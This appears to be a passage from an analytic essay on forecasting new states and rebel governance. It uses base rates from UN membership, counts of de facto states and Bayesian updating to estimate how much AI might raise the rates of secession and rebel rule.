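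Hegre and colleagues therefore asked contestants for a full range of probabilities. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both give an average of 1.2 deaths, but only the second is a warning of possible war.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) reports that location is easier to predict than timing, though precise locations are still hard. Along the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, and this happened in seven squares. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes the forecast as close to a blurred copy of the previous year's violence.

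Counting deaths has a more basic flaw as a measure of state fragmentation. Kalyvas found that a group that fully controls an area has few enemies left to kill there. If AI helped rebels govern a province quietly, deaths might fall and VIEWS could show an improvement just as the state was permanently losing the province.

### How often new states appear

A forecast of secession should start from how often it has succeeded. United Nations membership records show four clear cases since 1993:

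| New state | Joined the UN | How the home state came to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | May 1993 | Rebels won the war, and Ethiopia's new government accepted a referendum |
| Timor-Leste | September 2002 | Indonesia allowed a vote in 1999 and then gave up its claim |
| Montenegro | June 2006 | An agreement with Serbia allowed a referendum |
| South Sudan | July 2011 | A peace deal with Sudan promised a referendum |

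The count depends a little on definitions. Most governments never accepted Indonesia's annexation of East Timor, so some people would call its independence decolonisation. Kosovo isn't a UN member. The Czech Republic, Slovakia and Macedonia also joined the UN in 1993, but they came out of the dissolution of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia.

Four cases in 34 years is about 1.2 per decade. No new state has joined since South Sudan, but at that rate there is roughly a one-in-six chance of a gap this long, so it isn't strong evidence that secession has become harder. In all four cases the home state had agreed by the time the new state joined.

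If about 60 movements are seeking independence at any time, which is a rough assumption, each has about a 2% chance of success per decade. That chance is the product of four others:

P(new state) = P(bid) × P(control) × P(survival) × P(recognition)

Each term after the first assumes that the movement has got that far. The "before" figures below are guesses that multiply to 2%, and the "with AI" figures raise the chances of a bid and of control by 20% each:

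| Step | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The movement makes a serious bid | 50% | 60% |
| It gains control of its territory | 40% | 48% |
| It survives as a government | 50% | 50% |
| Other states recognise it | 20% | 20% |
| All four | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The product rises by 44%, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Across 60 movements, this means 1.7 new states per decade instead of 1.2, or only one extra state about every 19 years.

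Even this estimate may be too high. Movements that make a bid only because AI has made it easier are probably weaker than those that would have tried anyway, so a smaller share of them would win territory. Governments will use AI too, and if their gains cut the chance of survival by 31%, the whole increase disappears.

The calculation also implies that, if organising became easier but nothing else changed, there would be at most six new states per decade, even if every movement made a bid and every bid won territory. A higher number would require better odds of survival or recognition, and recognition depends mostly on the home state and the great powers.

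The best objection to this calculation is that new states tend to arrive in waves. Sixteen countries from the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia joined the UN between 1991 and 1993, and a count that begins with Eritrea leaves them out. They gained recognition because two central governments collapsed, which removed the home states' veto, and not because sixteen movements separately became better organised.

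Forecasters should therefore treat the collapse of a large state as a separate risk. If a federation had a 5% chance per decade of breaking into 15 new states, that would add an average of 0.75 states per decade. If AI doubled the chance to 10%, it would add another 0.75, more than the gain from making every separatist movement better organised. Hammond's argument could matter most here, since it concerns governments that can't keep up. But supporting it would take evidence that AI is splitting or paralysing central governments, which evidence about rebel clerks wouldn't provide.

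### Rebel rule and de facto states

Armed groups that only want to govern don't need the last step. Florea counts 34 de facto states between 1945 and 2011, or about five new ones per decade. Albert's dataset includes about 150 rebel groups that created at least one governing institution between 1945 and 2012, or about 22 per decade. The table applies the same 44% increase to both rates. For rebel groups, that is the combined effect if AI makes rebellions 20% more common and each group 20% more likely to govern.

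| Outcome | Past rate per decade | With a 44% increase | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised new state | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| De facto state | 5.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Rebel group with a governing institution | 22 | 32 | 10 |

The same proportional change produces about 20 times as many extra rebel governments as recognised states, because rebel governments are more common. Most would be small, since running one village school is enough to count as a rebel government. These averages may be too low for the present. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counted 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the most since 1946. But no new state had joined the UN since 2011, so more fighting doesn't reliably produce more states.

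The same percentage increase in risk matters much more where the risk is already high. If AI raised the chance of instability by a tenth everywhere, it would rise from about 7.2% to 7.9% for a country in the Task Force model's riskiest fifth, and from 0.30% to 0.33% for a country outside that group. A general claim that AI makes states break up should therefore barely change a forecast for Canada, but it could justify a small increase for Somalia.

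### What should change a forecast

New states are too rare to show whether AI is having an effect. At the old rate, a decade with none has a 30% chance of occurring, and with the 44% increase it still has an 18% chance. Evidence will come sooner from how armed groups and governments work:

| Observation | Effect on a forecast of more rebel rule |
|---|---|
| A group's courts or tax offices depend on AI in several districts for a year or more | Strong increase |
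| A group governs with fewer staff per resident and collects as much tax | Strong increase |
| A group moves from checkpoint tolls to household taxes soon after adopting AI | Moderate increase |
| Services continue after a group loses its trained staff | Moderate increase |
| Groups with AI units still build few civilian institutions | Moderate decrease |
| State courts and tax offices start working again in contested districts | Strong decrease |
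| Armies use captured devices to dismantle rebel administrations | Strong decrease |
| A group publishes AI-made propaganda | Almost none |

Staffing is the easiest of these to measure. The NDC-R in eastern Congo had one member for every 16 people it taxed. If a similar group managed with one for every 40, something else would be doing the work of many members. Observers would still need to check whether the group had cut clerks or fighters, because drones could produce the same ratio by replacing fighters.

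Some events would create a new state but provide little evidence about AI's effects. If Papua New Guinea's parliament accepted Bougainville's independence, forecasters should raise their estimate for Bougainville at once, but raise their estimates for other regions only if the reasons for the decision apply there too, for instance if AI had convinced sceptical politicians that a very small state could run itself.

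How much a forecaster should revise her estimate depends on how much more likely an observation is if AI makes rebel government cheaper than if it does not. Suppose she gives that claim a 30% chance. She thinks there is a 60% chance of reports of an AI-run rebel tax office within two years if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Because the reports would be three times as likely if the claim is true, they should raise her estimate to 56%. If none appeared in that time, it should fall to 18%. AI propaganda videos are weaker evidence, because groups will make them either way. If the chances of seeing one were 95% and 90%, a video would raise her estimate only from 30% to 31%.

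The forecaster should also allow for slow reporting. Juelich's study of Boko Haram came out in July 2026 but mostly covered 2023 and 2024. If researchers would miss half of all AI-run tax offices, the chances of a report fall to 30% and 10%. A report would still raise her estimate to 56%, but two years without one should lower it only to 25%.
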